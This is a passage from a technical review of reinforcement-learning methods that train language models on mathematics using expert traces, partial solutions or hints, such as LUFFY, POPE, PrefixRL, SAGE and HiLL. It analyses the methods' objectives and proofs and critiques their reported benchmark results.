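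As stated, the inequality never guarantees a gain when the reward is 0 or 1, because $L_\mu(\pi)$ is then at most $\text{TV}(\pi,\mu)/\sigma$ and $\sigma$ is at most one half, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The constants are loose, however. For such rewards each 2 can be replaced with 1, which makes the bound useful for a behaviour policy close to $\pi_k$. It remains useless for a foreign source. If the helper and the policy almost never write the same answer, the last distance in the bound is close to 1 and cancels the largest possible gain. Hard prompts also weaken the bound, because the factor $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$ rises from 1 at a success rate of 50% to about 9 at 1%. In the experiments, the behaviour policy was a copy of the model from a few updates earlier, and the off-policy version did as well as the on-policy one or better.

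Sakhi and colleagues explain why methods with no importance weights can be stable. They study an objective that raises the log-probability of good answers and adds a penalty, of strength $\beta$, on the squared change in log-probability since the behaviour policy. The usual KL penalty has an optimum that multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is its advantage. Under the squared penalty, the factor $\rho$ satisfies

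$$\log\rho+c\,\rho=\frac{A}{\beta}$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If $c$ is positive, large advantages have much less effect. With $A/\beta=10$ and $c=1$, the factor is about 7.9, compared with $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism, because the policy doesn't stake everything on a few answers that happened to score well. It depends on the baseline. They show that one published choice makes $c$ negative, which exaggerates large advantages, and that adding $\beta$ to the ordinary advantage keeps $c$ at 1 or above. With Qwen3-8B and samples from copies 32 to 256 updates old, the adjusted version trained stably where the published one became unstable.

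All three defences are therefore convincing mainly for stale copies of the policy, even where the algebra allows any source. Staleness is easier to control, since a trainer can bring the ratios back towards 1 by refreshing the copy more often. Refreshing doesn't close the gap between a policy and its helper, because the helper is useful only while it writes things the policy would not. Sakhi and colleagues' pessimism keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy, which is cautious when the behaviour policy is a recent copy of the same model but amounts to imitation when it is a stronger model.

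## What happens when a stronger model's full solution is added?

Adding a stronger model's solution to the training group restores a learning signal on problems where every rollout fails. In LUFFY (Yan et al., 2025), the best-known version, this addition alone did slightly worse than ordinary training. The reported gains appeared only after Yan and colleagues changed how strongly the policy imitates each token and stopped clipping updates from the policy's own rollouts. The resulting method is close to imitation that weakens as the policy improves.

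### One expert trace among eight samples

Yan and colleagues started with 94,000 mathematics problems and solutions to them by DeepSeek-R1. They dropped solutions that were longer than 8,192 tokens or had a wrong final answer, which left about 45,000, so every expert trace earns a reward of 1. Each trace joins seven of the policy's own rollouts. If $k$ of the seven are correct, the baseline is $(k+1)/8$ and the advantages are

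$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{7-k}{8},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\frac{k+1}{8}$$

The trace gets the same advantage as a correct rollout: 0.875 when all seven rollouts fail, 0.5 when three succeed, and 0 when all succeed. Guidance therefore fades on each problem as the policy learns to solve it, without a schedule. When all seven fail, each gets a small penalty, but their effects nearly cancel on average, so the policy learns almost entirely from the trace.

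The objective has a separate term for each source:

$$J_{\text{mixed}}=\frac1Z\left[\sum_{t}\text{CLIP}\big(\hat r_t,A^*\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_{t}\text{CLIP}\big(r_{i,t},A_i\big)\right],\qquad \hat r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})}{\pi_\phi(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})}$$

Here $y^*$ is the expert trace, $A^*$ its advantage, $\pi_\phi$ the expert's distribution, $Z$ a normalising constant, and CLIP the usual minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. Yan and colleagues call this mixed-policy GRPO. Both terms sum over tokens, so longer traces count for more. In *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Su, Guan and colleagues (2025) measured a LUFFY run in which expert text made up about 18% of the training tokens, although only one sample in eight was an expert trace.

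### The theorem and the implementation

Yan and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for importance-weighted updates of this kind. It assumes that the objective is smooth, that no gradient is larger than $\sigma$, and that every importance weight lies between two positive limits, $\underline w$ and $\overline w$. Then after $K$ steps

$$\min_{k<K}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta^k)\|^2\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(J^*-J^0)\,L\,\overline w}{K\,\underline w}}$$

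where $J^0$ and $J^*$ are the starting and best possible values of the objective and $L$ limits how quickly its gradient can change. The right-hand side shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so at some point in a long enough run the gradient must be small.

A small gradient is a weak guarantee here, because the policy's gradient is already close to zero on problems it almost never solves, and those are the problems the expert was supposed to help with. The proof also wrongly takes the importance weight outside the average, as if it were independent of the sample it multiplies. An importance weight depends on the sample by definition. The proof therefore covers only ordinary gradient steps of varying size, and doesn't show that weighting expert traces gives the right direction.

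The implementation departs further from the theorem. Because Yan and colleagues set the ratio's denominator to 1, $\hat r_t$ is the policy's probability for the expert's token. It can't exceed 1, but it can be arbitrarily small, so it has no positive lower limit $\underline w$. If the policy gives a single token a probability of one in a million, the bound becomes 1,000 times looser. The proof uses the ratio for a whole solution, which is even smaller.

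They also drop clipping for the trace, arguing that it would be unbalanced when the expert's probability is 1. Dropping it changes nothing, because only the upper limit affects rewarded samples, and a ratio that never exceeds 1 can't reach that limit.

The expert's term is now

$$A^*\sum_t \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

The sum is the expected number of tokens in the trace that the policy would guess correctly, given everything the expert wrote before each one. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) study the same loss as supervised training in *Beyond Log Likelihood* and describe it as maximising average prediction accuracy.

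The approximation uses the policy's probability alone, instead of dividing it by the expert's. If the policy gives a token 0.02 and the expert gives it 0.8, the correct ratio is 0.025 and the approximation of 0.02 is close. If both give a token 0.1, the correct ratio is 1 and the approximation is ten times too small. The approximation therefore works only where the expert had one sensible continuation rather than several.

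*RePO* (2026) raises a different objection, that LUFFY forces the expert's tokens into the policy's vocabulary, which makes the updates inconsistent and training unstable on hard problems. This would be a serious problem if the trainer divided one model's token probabilities by another's, but LUFFY fixes the denominator at 1, so the policy only has to score the text in its own tokens, which it can do for any text. LUFFY can be unstable, but there is better evidence that the missing clipping on its rollouts is the cause.

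### Why variety collapses

Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, plain mixing multiplies each expert token's log-probability gradient by the policy's probability for that token. A token with probability 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of one with probability 0.01. Yan and colleagues found that plain mixing improved faster than on-policy training at first, then levelled off and ended at about the same accuracy. Entropy also fell much faster than in on-policy training. Their explanation is that the policy raises the objective by increasing the probability of expert tokens that were already likely. The probabilities of unlikely tokens, which may carry the reasoning the policy lacks, hardly change.

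Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive a formula that makes this more precise. For a policy that gives each possible next token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the entropy is $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. A small gradient step that rewards token $k$ with strength $\alpha$ changes it by

$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\Big(S_k-\sum_i p_iS_i\Big),\qquad S_i=p_i\,(H+\ln p_i)$$

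Suppose three words are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Rewarding the most likely word lowers the entropy by $0.14\alpha$, while rewarding the second or third raises it by $0.33\alpha$ or $0.32\alpha$. If each word is rewarded as often as the policy would write it, and always with the same $\alpha$, these effects cancel exactly.

Plain mixing upsets this balance because it makes $\alpha$ proportional to the word's probability. In the example, the average change becomes about −0.05 per unit of step size, even though the expert's choices match the policy's. An expert that often picks unlikely words would push this average up, but plain mixing gives those words the least weight.

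### The shaping function

Yan and colleagues' remedy, which they call policy shaping, passes the ratio through

$$f(x)=\frac{x}{x+\gamma},\qquad \gamma=0.1$$

before it enters the objective. The curve is steep near zero and flat near one, so raising an unlikely token's probability adds much more to the objective than raising a likely token's by the same amount. The weight on the log-probability gradient becomes

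$$f'(\pi)\,\pi=\frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi+0.1)^2}$$

Under LUFFY's policy shaping, a token's weight in the gradient peaks at 0.25 when its probability is 0.1 and declines on both sides. The weight is about ten times that under plain mixing for very unlikely tokens, and a tenth of it for a token with probability 0.9. In the three-word example, shaping changes the average entropy change from −0.05 to +0.01. Entropy was also higher with LUFFY in the training runs. The on-policy run's entropy was close to zero after about 200 steps, while LUFFY's stayed higher throughout and sometimes rose.

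Yan and colleagues also argue that shaping reduces the variance of the importance weights. Their analysis assumes that the weights average 1 and, in one special case, that they follow an exponential distribution. But the method they ran sets the expert's probability to 1, so no weight can exceed 1 and neither assumption fits. The entropy argument is a better reason to expect shaping to help.

### How strongly each loss imitates

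Su and colleagues start from SFT and reach a different curve. Ordinary SFT gives every expert token's log-probability gradient a weight of 1. This scales the gradient of the probability itself by $1/\pi$, which is very large for tokens to which the policy assigns very low probability. To illustrate the problem, they train a model with two peaks to imitate a distribution with three. Partway through training, the model puts probability in the gaps between peaks, where neither its initial distribution nor the target had any. They argue that in a language model this appears as repetition and garbled text, and that the damage is immediate if the policy has to generate its own rollouts between imitation steps.

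Their trust-region SFT loss limits the scaling:

$$\nabla L=-\sum_t\frac{1}{\max\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t}),\,\alpha\big)}\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is a probability threshold. Tokens above it get full SFT weight, and tokens below it get $\pi/\alpha$. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary SFT, a threshold of 1 gives plain mixing, and values in between give a loss between the two. Su and colleagues tried six thresholds, including both extremes, and chose 0.1 because it worked best.

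The table compares the weights at three token probabilities, before multiplying by any advantage. (*MOER* instead compares the weights on $\nabla\pi$, which are these weights divided by $\pi$.) The last column shows where training with each loss alone would settle if, at some point in a solution, the expert chose among four words 60%, 30%, 6% and 4% of the time.

| Loss | Weight at 0.01 | Weight at 0.1 | Weight at 0.9 | Settles on (%) |
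|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| LUFFY | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 51, 33, 9, 6 |
| Trust-region SFT | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 67, 33, 0, 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60, 30, 6, 4 |

Plain mixing rewards the policy for guessing the expert's next word, and it guesses right most often by always choosing the most common one. The expert's term therefore has its optimum at zero entropy, so the collapse in variety is more than a side effect of early training. Su and colleagues prove that the optimum is at zero entropy for their own loss, which drops the expert's rare choices and scales up the rest. LUFFY's term has its optimum at a distribution flatter than the expert's, where each word's probability is a constant times the square root of the expert's probability, minus 0.1. In practice, a policy sees one expert trace per problem and also learns from its own rollouts,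 so these optima show only the direction in which each term pushes the policy.

Yan and colleagues treat the small weight that plain mixing gives to tokens that are unlikely under the policy as its main flaw. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) instead recommends giving these tokens little weight, by multiplying each token's SFT loss by the token's probability. This weighting is exactly that of plain mixing, and the paper credits it with steadier updates and better generalisation.

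Li and colleagues' experiments explain part of the disagreement. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens of the mathematics training solutions an average probability of 0.81. The model scored 22.7% on five benchmarks after ordinary SFT on those solutions, and 36.5% with the plain-probability loss. An SFT loss that ignored every token with a probability below 0.2 raised the score to 38.2%. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, the choice of loss made no clear difference. On puzzles built from letters drawn in text characters, where the average was about 0.01, ordinary SFT did best. Unlikely tokens seem to be mostly noise when the model already knows the subject, but to contain most of what it needs to learn when it doesn't.

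This seems to conflict with the results of Yan and colleagues, who used the same base model, also on mathematics, and found that putting more weight on unlikely tokens helped. Their traces came from DeepSeek-R1, whose long solutions with frequent self-checking were probably less familiar to the model. Loss of variety may also do little harm when training consists only of imitation, but reinforcement learning needs some rollouts that differ from the rest.

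### Softened SFT

*MOER* describes all such losses as essentially softened SFT, and the algebra largely supports this. Every trace is correct, so its advantage is never negative, and the expert's term can only make the expert's tokens more likely. The losses differ only in how strongly they do this. LUFFY's outputs also look imitative. Yan and colleagues used BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, to compare each model's solutions to 1,000 new problems with DeepSeek-R1's. The on-policy model scored 8.8, LUFFY 44.8 and an SFT model 57.5.

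*MOER* backs the claim with an experiment that tests different losses in the same training method. With its own loss, a scaled-down trust-region SFT, the trained model averaged 49.1 on six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 48.2 with LUFFY's loss and, with the losses of two other mixing methods, 48.9 (CHORD) and 46.9 (Prefix-RFT).

These differences are small, but the comparison leaves out SFT without any softening. Su and colleagues included it in an experiment that gave the policy expert prefixes of varying length and changed only the loss on the expert's text. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 52.7 with no loss on that text, 53.6 with LUFFY's loss, 56.6 with trust-region SFT and 32.3 with ordinary SFT. Ordinary SFT also hurt in Yan and colleagues' experiments, though less severely. Reinforcement learning with an ordinary SFT loss on the trace averaged 40.1 on their benchmarks, 5.4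 points below on-policy training. The softening therefore makes imitation usable inside reinforcement learning.

The name also fits some of these losses better than others. Plain mixing pushes unlikely tokens less than SFT does, but it leads to a sharper distribution. LUFFY softens SFT a second time through the advantage, which reduces imitation on each problem as the policy's success rate on it rises, whereas SFT on a fixed dataset keeps imitating solutions to problems the model can already solve.

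The overall strength of the guidance may matter as much as the shape of the curve. When *MOER* repeated Su and colleagues' full method, training collapsed and average accuracy fell to 2.0. *MOER* attributes the collapse to the amount of guidance, which could make up four of every eight samples. Its own method multiplies nearly the same loss by 0.2, which lowers the three weights in the table to 0.02, 0.2 and 0.2, much closer to LUFFY's.

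### Results

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps. With LUFFY, the model averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for on-policy training that used the same problems and eight rollouts per problem. The gains were largest on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems (57.2 against 46.8), and on the 2025 AIME, an American competition (23.1 against 15.3). LUFFY did slightly worse than on-policy training on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions.

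The abstract's larger figures, gains of 6.4 points in mathematics and 6.2 on general reasoning, come from comparisons with earlier models that other teams had trained on different data. Against Yan and colleagues' own on-policy run, the gain on general reasoning was only half a point (57.8 against 57.3). LUFFY also beat their version of SFT-then-RL, but Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) later overturned that result in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* by fixing software bugs that had weakened the SFT stage.

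The ablation shows where the gain over on-policy training came from:

| Training | Average of six |
|---|---|
| On-policy | 45.5 |
| On-policy, with shaping | 42.0 |
| On-policy, without clipping | 44.9 |
| Plain mixing | 44.4 |
| Mixing, with shaping | 47.8 |
| Mixing, with shaping, without clipping on rollouts | 50.1 |

Adding the trace alone did not improve accuracy here, and may have lowered it slightly. Shaping added 3.4 points, and removing clipping from the policy's own rollouts added another 2.3. Neither change helped without the trace, so the gain doesn't come only from better on-policy training. No run combines plain mixing with unclipped rollouts, so we can't tell whether shaping is still needed once clipping is removed. Yan and colleagues also tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and found that accuracy dropped notably on either side of 0.1. They seem to have compared these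 values on the same benchmark average that they report, so some of the gain may come from tuning to the test.

LUFFY removed the clipping because the trace pulls the policy a long way in a few steps, so many more tokens in the policy's rollouts reach the clipping limits and stop contributing to the update. Without clipping, though, a rewarded token whose probability has tripled since sampling gets three times the normal weight instead of none. *MOER* found that LUFFY became unstable late in training under its original settings, which take two gradient steps on each batch of rollouts. LUFFY collapsed midway through training with four steps per batch, and it also collapsed on a 14-billion-parameter model. *MOER*'s method restores the clipping, with limits of 0.8 and 1.24, and remained stable in all these settings.

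Later reruns of LUFFY on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower than the original. *MOER* reports an average of 48.4, and Limozin and colleagues got 46.3 from a single run. Across the original result and these reruns, LUFFY scored 0.8 to 4.6 points above the original on-policy score of 45.5. This range is rough, because Limozin and colleagues report no on-policy run and *MOER* lists the same on-policy figures as Yan and colleagues.

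Expert traces should help most when the policy can't make progress alone. Yan and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which has much less mathematical knowledge. They used an easy set of 7,300 problems, with DeepSeek-R1 solutions of up to 2,000 tokens, and a hard set of 25,400, with solutions of up to 4,000. On-policy training worked on the easy set, but its reward fell to zero on the hard set. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both.

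After training on the easy set, LUFFY averaged 13.2 on the six benchmarks, compared with 9.6 for on-policy training and 17.1 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model. When Limozin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LUFFY on the full problem set, the reward stayed mostly flat for 500 steps and never passed 30%. They attribute this to dilution, since each group contains one useful trace and seven rollouts that almost always fail. LUFFY's loss also gives very little weight to the expert tokens to which such a policy assigns the lowest probability, which are the tokens it most needs to learn.

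## Can a hint or partial solution help without being imitated?

A hint or partial solution can help without being imitated, at least in mathematics. When a policy is rewarded only for how it continues from that help, it also gets better at solving the same problems without it. On new problems, the reported gains over ordinary training range from about one point to more than ten. It is less clear why the skill carries over.

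Some methods keep the hint in the context during the update, so the data stay on-policy, while others remove it, which makes the data off-policy. In the example of the zeros at the end of 100!, keeping the hint makes the policy better at counting the extra fives when the prompt mentions them, but only removing the hint rewards the policy for counting them without it.

### Continuing a partial solution

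POPE, Qu and colleagues' method, keeps the help in the prompt, which contains the problem, the opening of a human-written solution (the prefix), and an instruction to study that prefix and continue from it. If no prefix gets the untrained model to a correct answer, POPE uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Each problem keeps the same prefix throughout training. Half of the training prompts are guided in this way, and the other half contain the same problems alone.

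The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems and two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. All figures are percentages from tests in which the model had no help, and the competition scores are for a single attempt.

| Training | Hard set, 1 attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Ordinary RL | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
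| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary RL, plus 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| POPE, plus 1,000 easy problems | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| SFT on prefixes and the model's own completions | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

The last row is the most relevant to imitation. This SFT run used the same prefixes as POPE, followed by correct completions that the model had written itself, but it trained the model to reproduce the prefixes as well. It did much worse than POPE on every measure, and worse than ordinary reinforcement learning too. When reinforcement learning followed this SFT, the model could solve virtually no more hard problems than with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY with the human solutions, but couldn't get it to train stably.

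POPE's advantage over ordinary training is smaller, and it is clearest when the training set also contains many easy problems. Ordinary training then nearly stops improving on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns reward at the expense of other problems. Guidance lets the model earn reward on the hard problems too. But the model is tested on the same hard problems it trained on, so some of the improvement there may come from remembered answers. With the easy problems included, POPE's gain was only 0.1 points on AIME but 3.4 on HMMT.

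In addition, the untrained model could evidently solve some of the problems, though very rarely. They were selected because it had failed all 128 attempts at each, but in the later evaluation it solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts.

In PrefixRL, Setlur and colleagues get partial solutions from the base model itself. They sample answers to each problem until the model solves it, then cut the successful trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The training set contains 1,000 hard problems, each in its original form and in three versions with prefixes. The main test model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had first trained on long reasoning traces. It had failed all 512 attempts at each of these problems, so finding a successful trace took a lot of sampling, and the comparisons include the compute used for it.

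With equal computation, PrefixRL finished about 45 points more accurate on the plain training problems than the strongest competitor, SFT on the same traces followed by reinforcement learning. It matched that competitor with half the computation. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the lead was 30 points. The gains extended to new problems. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%, and PrefixRL was 12 points ahead of the same competitor. PrefixRL also beat LUFFY and reinforcement learning that trained on the traces with importance weights.

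The prefixes don't have to resemble the policy's own writing. When Setlur and colleagues gave the Llama model prefixes from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the results were about as good as with its own. A prefix seems to help if it reaches the decisive idea. On five example problems, accuracy stayed near zero as the prefix grew, then jumped once it included a key step, such as a particular lemma.

PrefixRL also makes training steadier, with gradients that were larger on average and less noisy than with ordinary training or importance-weighted traces. Importance weighting gave some expert tokens weights of around 0.001, and its gradient eventually spiked. PrefixRL samples less than half as many tokens per batch as ordinary training, because the policy writes only what follows the prefix.

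### Hints the policy writes itself

SAGE, from Liao and colleagues, gives the policy a short plan based on a reference solution when it fails a problem, without showing it the solution itself during the attempt. The trainer first samples a group of rollouts from the plain prompt. If all of them fail, a copy of the current policy writes the plan from the reference solution, and the policy tries again with the plan in its prompt. The plan can have three levels of detail, and the trainer moves up a level only if every rollout fails again. The plan stays in the prompt for the update.

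The hint that brings the policy closest to a 50% success rate changes as the policy improves, which is the reason for writing hints during training. Liao and colleagues tested this idea on about 4,500 prompts that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had never solved during ordinary training. Ten different hints per prompt, all written before training, gave 0.9 points more than a single fixed hint. Writing new hints during training added another 2.0 points.

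The main experiment used 15,000 prompts of mixed difficulty. Scaf-GRPO, one of the methods compared, also adds hints when a group fails, but its hints come from a stronger model, in this case GPT-5.2. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | LUFFY | Scaf-GRPO | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8 | 21.9 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 23.9 |
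| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8 | 68.7 | 60.6 | 68.5 | 70.0 |

SAGE has the best average on all three models, while LUFFY leaves two of them worse than before training. This is some evidence for hints over imitation. But SAGE's gains over GRPO are small (1.2 to 2.0 points), and each score is from the best of ten checkpoints, selected on these same benchmarks, which inflates the results for every method in the table.

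For Llama, SAGE cut the share of prompts that never produced a correct rollout from 40.2% to 30.0%, which plausibly explains the gain. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%. Almost all of that model's gain comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, and SAGE and GRPO are nearly level on the other five benchmarks.

SAGE also took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mostly because it may have to sample a problem at several hint levels before any attempt succeeds. A faster version chooses the hint level based on the previous pass through the data. It took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and scored 41.9, which keeps most of the gain. Liao and colleagues didn't test how well GRPO would do with the extra training time.

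### Why would the skill carry over?

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer as stitching. Suppose 1 in 100 plain rollouts reaches a promising point in the solution, and 1 in 100 of those finishes correctly, so that 1 in 10,000 succeeds overall. If guided training teaches the policy to finish from that point half the time, 1 in 200 plain rollouts succeeds. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a success rises from 0.08% to about 4%, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then reward the steps that led to the promising point.

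This still requires the policy to reach such a point on its own, which may be very unlikely after a long prefix. Qu and colleagues respond that reasoning models restate the problem, check earlier steps, and go back to try something else. A guided rollout therefore often passes through text much like the beginning of an unguided attempt, and the policy learns to succeed from there as well.

To test this, they changed the instruction so that the policy had to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of the prefix. The policy trained this way solved more of the guided problems, but fewer of the plain ones within 32 attempts. On one problem they examined closely, the policy trained with the original instruction reused ideas from the guided solution when given the plain prompt, while the policy trained with the changed instruction mostly did not.

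The result fits the explanation, but it also fits others. The changed instruction also makes guided answers look less like complete solutions, since they start in the middle and can't refer back. We would expect the same drop under any account in which transfer depends on how similar guided answers are to plain ones.

Setlur and colleagues think stitching can't fully explain the improvement. When a model trained only on prefixed problems gets better at plain ones, they call it back-generalization. When they trained on prefixes from a limited range of lengths, accuracy rose first near those lengths, then with shorter prefixes, and finally with no prefix. When they used only very long prefixes, plain problems took much longer to improve, but the effect was measurable after 800 steps.

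Setlur and colleagues then trained on prefixes of a single trace and tracked which ideas the policy used. At the start, close to 90% of its answers to one prefixed problem mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which also appeared in more than half of the prefixes. During training, the policy gradually dropped it in favour of Dirichlet's theorem, which fewer than 2% of its early answers had mentioned. The policy abandoned the prefixes' approach, so it wasn't copying them. The same shift appeared in its answers to the problem without a prefix, on which it never trained. They conclude that training changed internal representations that the policy uses both with and without a prefix.

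Another of their experiments replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution. They chose two hard problems that can be solved with the same strategy and trained the policy on the first, with the second and its solution in context. The policy then solved the first problem within four attempts 63% of the time, and the second, which it had seen only in context, 60% of the time. Ordinary training on the first problem alone reached 18% on that problem and helped little with the second. When the two problems were unrelated, the worked solution made no difference. The effect is large, but the experiment involved only three problems. The solution to the second problem was also in context throughout training, so the policy had many chances to learn from it, for instance by going over it again in its answers.

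The two explanations are closer than they sound. Amrith Setlur worked on both papers, and Qu and colleagues also say that overlap depends on the network treating similar texts alike. The explanations differ on whether the policy must write something like the start of a plain solution during guided training, or whether what it learns can transfer through shared parameters to text it never produced. The keyword experiment favours shared parameters, but it only counts mentions of a theorem, so it can't rule out overlap in the rest of the reasoning.

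Setlur and colleagues also prove two results about training on plain and prefixed problems together. The first is that any policy that maximizes the combined reward also maximizes the reward on the plain problems. They assume that the traces are correct and that some policy in the model class could reproduce them with certainty. Such a policy would solve both versions of every problem, so a policy that falls short on the plain versions can't maximize the combined reward. This means the two goals don't conflict at the optimum, but it doesn't show that training on one helps with the other. The theorem also can't explain back-generalization, because it holds only when the objective includes the plain problems.

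The second result concerns speed. For an idealised algorithm that makes $T$ updates, each with $N$ completions, the gap between the resulting policy and the best one is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\mu$ is the source of the traces, and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate functions for predicting reward. If the traces are the initial policy's own rare successes, the divergence is the logarithm of the number of attempts that a success takes. It is 9.2 for one success in 10,000 attempts and 13.8 for one in a million. A problem that is a hundred times harder therefore needs only about one and a half times as many updates, as far as the first term goes.

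Intuitively, the policy can learn a solution backwards. If a problem has ten steps with two options each, only one of them right, guessing from the start succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. With the first nine steps given, guessing succeeds half the time. Once the policy has learned the last step, it can practise the last two, and so on. In the worst case, ordinary training needs exponentially more samples as answers get longer. But the argument for learning backwards requires prefixes of every length, and the experiments used none between 0% and 40%, so back-generalization has to make up for the missing lengths.

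### Measuring dependence on the hint

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* describes HiLL, a method intended to choose hints that will transfer. HiLL trains a second model to write the hints. When every rollout on a problem fails, this model receives the problem, one failed rollout and a reference solution, and proposes four hints. The policy attempts the problem with each hint, and the rollouts from the best hint form the group used to update the policy, with the hint kept in the context.

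The method scores a hint partly by how much the policy's correct answers depend on it. For an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ with hint $h$, the hint reliance is

$$\rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

It is near zero if the policy would have been about as likely to write the answer anyway. Let $p_h$ and $p$ be the success rates with and without the hint. Dividing each answer's probability by the success rate gives its share of the correct answers, so the average reliance over correct hinted answers splits into two parts:

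$$\rho_c=\log\frac{p_h}{p}+D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,h,\text{correct})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\text{correct})\big)$$

The divergence can't be negative, and so

$$p\ \ge\ p_h\,e^{-\rho_c}$$

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* presents this inequality as a guarantee that low reliance means strong transfer. That is a generous reading, because both success rates are measured on the current policy, and the inequality doesn't show how much the next update will improve the success rate without a hint. If the policy succeeds 0.1% of the time without a hint and 50% with it, the reliance is at least $\log 500\approx 6.2$ for any such hint. Among equally effective hints, though, the measure favours those that lead to solutions the policy might have written anyway, which is sensible.

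The working version is further from the theorem because it divides reliance by the length of the answer. It scores a hint by multiplying the chance of a mixed group by $e^{-\hat\rho/0.3}$, where $\hat\rho$ is this reliance per token. For a 1,000-token answer with a total reliance of 50, the theorem guarantees a plain success rate of at least $p_h e^{-50}$, which is practically zero, but the working version reduces the hint's score by only 15%.

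The reliance term seems to help in practice. HiLL averaged 24.6 on the six mathematics benchmarks with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 44.2 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without the reliance term, it averaged 23.7 and 42.7. Liao and colleagues' published scores for SAGE were 23.9 and 42.3. HiLL took about 3.8 times as long per training step as GRPO with Llama and 2.6 times as long with Qwen.

The reliance term also changed the hints. For a problem about a moving line segment, the hint writer trained with the term suggested expressing the intersection through a parameter and then eliminating that parameter. The hint writer trained without the term wrote a longer hint, 108 words, that set up the coordinates and equations. The shorter hint led to success 13% of the time, compared with 38% for the longer one.

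Low reliance doesn't prevent leaks, however. Another of the paper's conceptual hints, for a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, gives the expected result as "just above 25", when the diagonal is exactly 25. HiLL is supposed to reject hints that reveal the answer, but this one nearly does. A leaked number can change the end of a solution while leaving most of its words as likely as before, so reliance per token will barely change.

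### Removing the hint before the update

In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) remove the hint before updating the policy. Their model, also called Beacon, answers questions about images and can write Python code to crop, rotate or measure them. When all eight of the policy's rollouts without a hint fail, Gemini 3.1 Pro tries to solve the problem with code. If its answer is correct, it turns the main steps into a hint that leaves the answer out. The policy produces eight more rollouts with this hint, and the trainer scores them against one another. The trainer then restores the original prompt and updates the policy as if it had produced these rollouts without the hint.

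The text now follows a prompt that didn't produce it. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues use the same importance ratio as Nath and colleagues' Guide, in which only the denominator is conditioned on the hint. Suppose the hint is to enlarge the top left corner of an image, and this raises the probability of the corresponding token from 0.005 to 0.5. If the rollout succeeds, that token gets a weight of 0.01, while routine tokens that the hint didn't affect get a weight of about 1. The update therefore mostly reinforces what the policy would have written anyway, and barely reinforces the decision that came from the hint. Without the ratio, the update would mostly reinforce that decision, but it would have the bias that the ratio corrects.

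Hints improved Beacon modestly. Its average over 13 benchmarks was 57.1 after SFT and ordinary GRPO, and adding hints raised it to 57.6. When training also used a reward that discourages unnecessary tool use, hints raised the average from 57.8 to 59.0. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their ratio with other corrections or try keeping the hint, so these results show the value of hints in general but don't show whether removing them helped.

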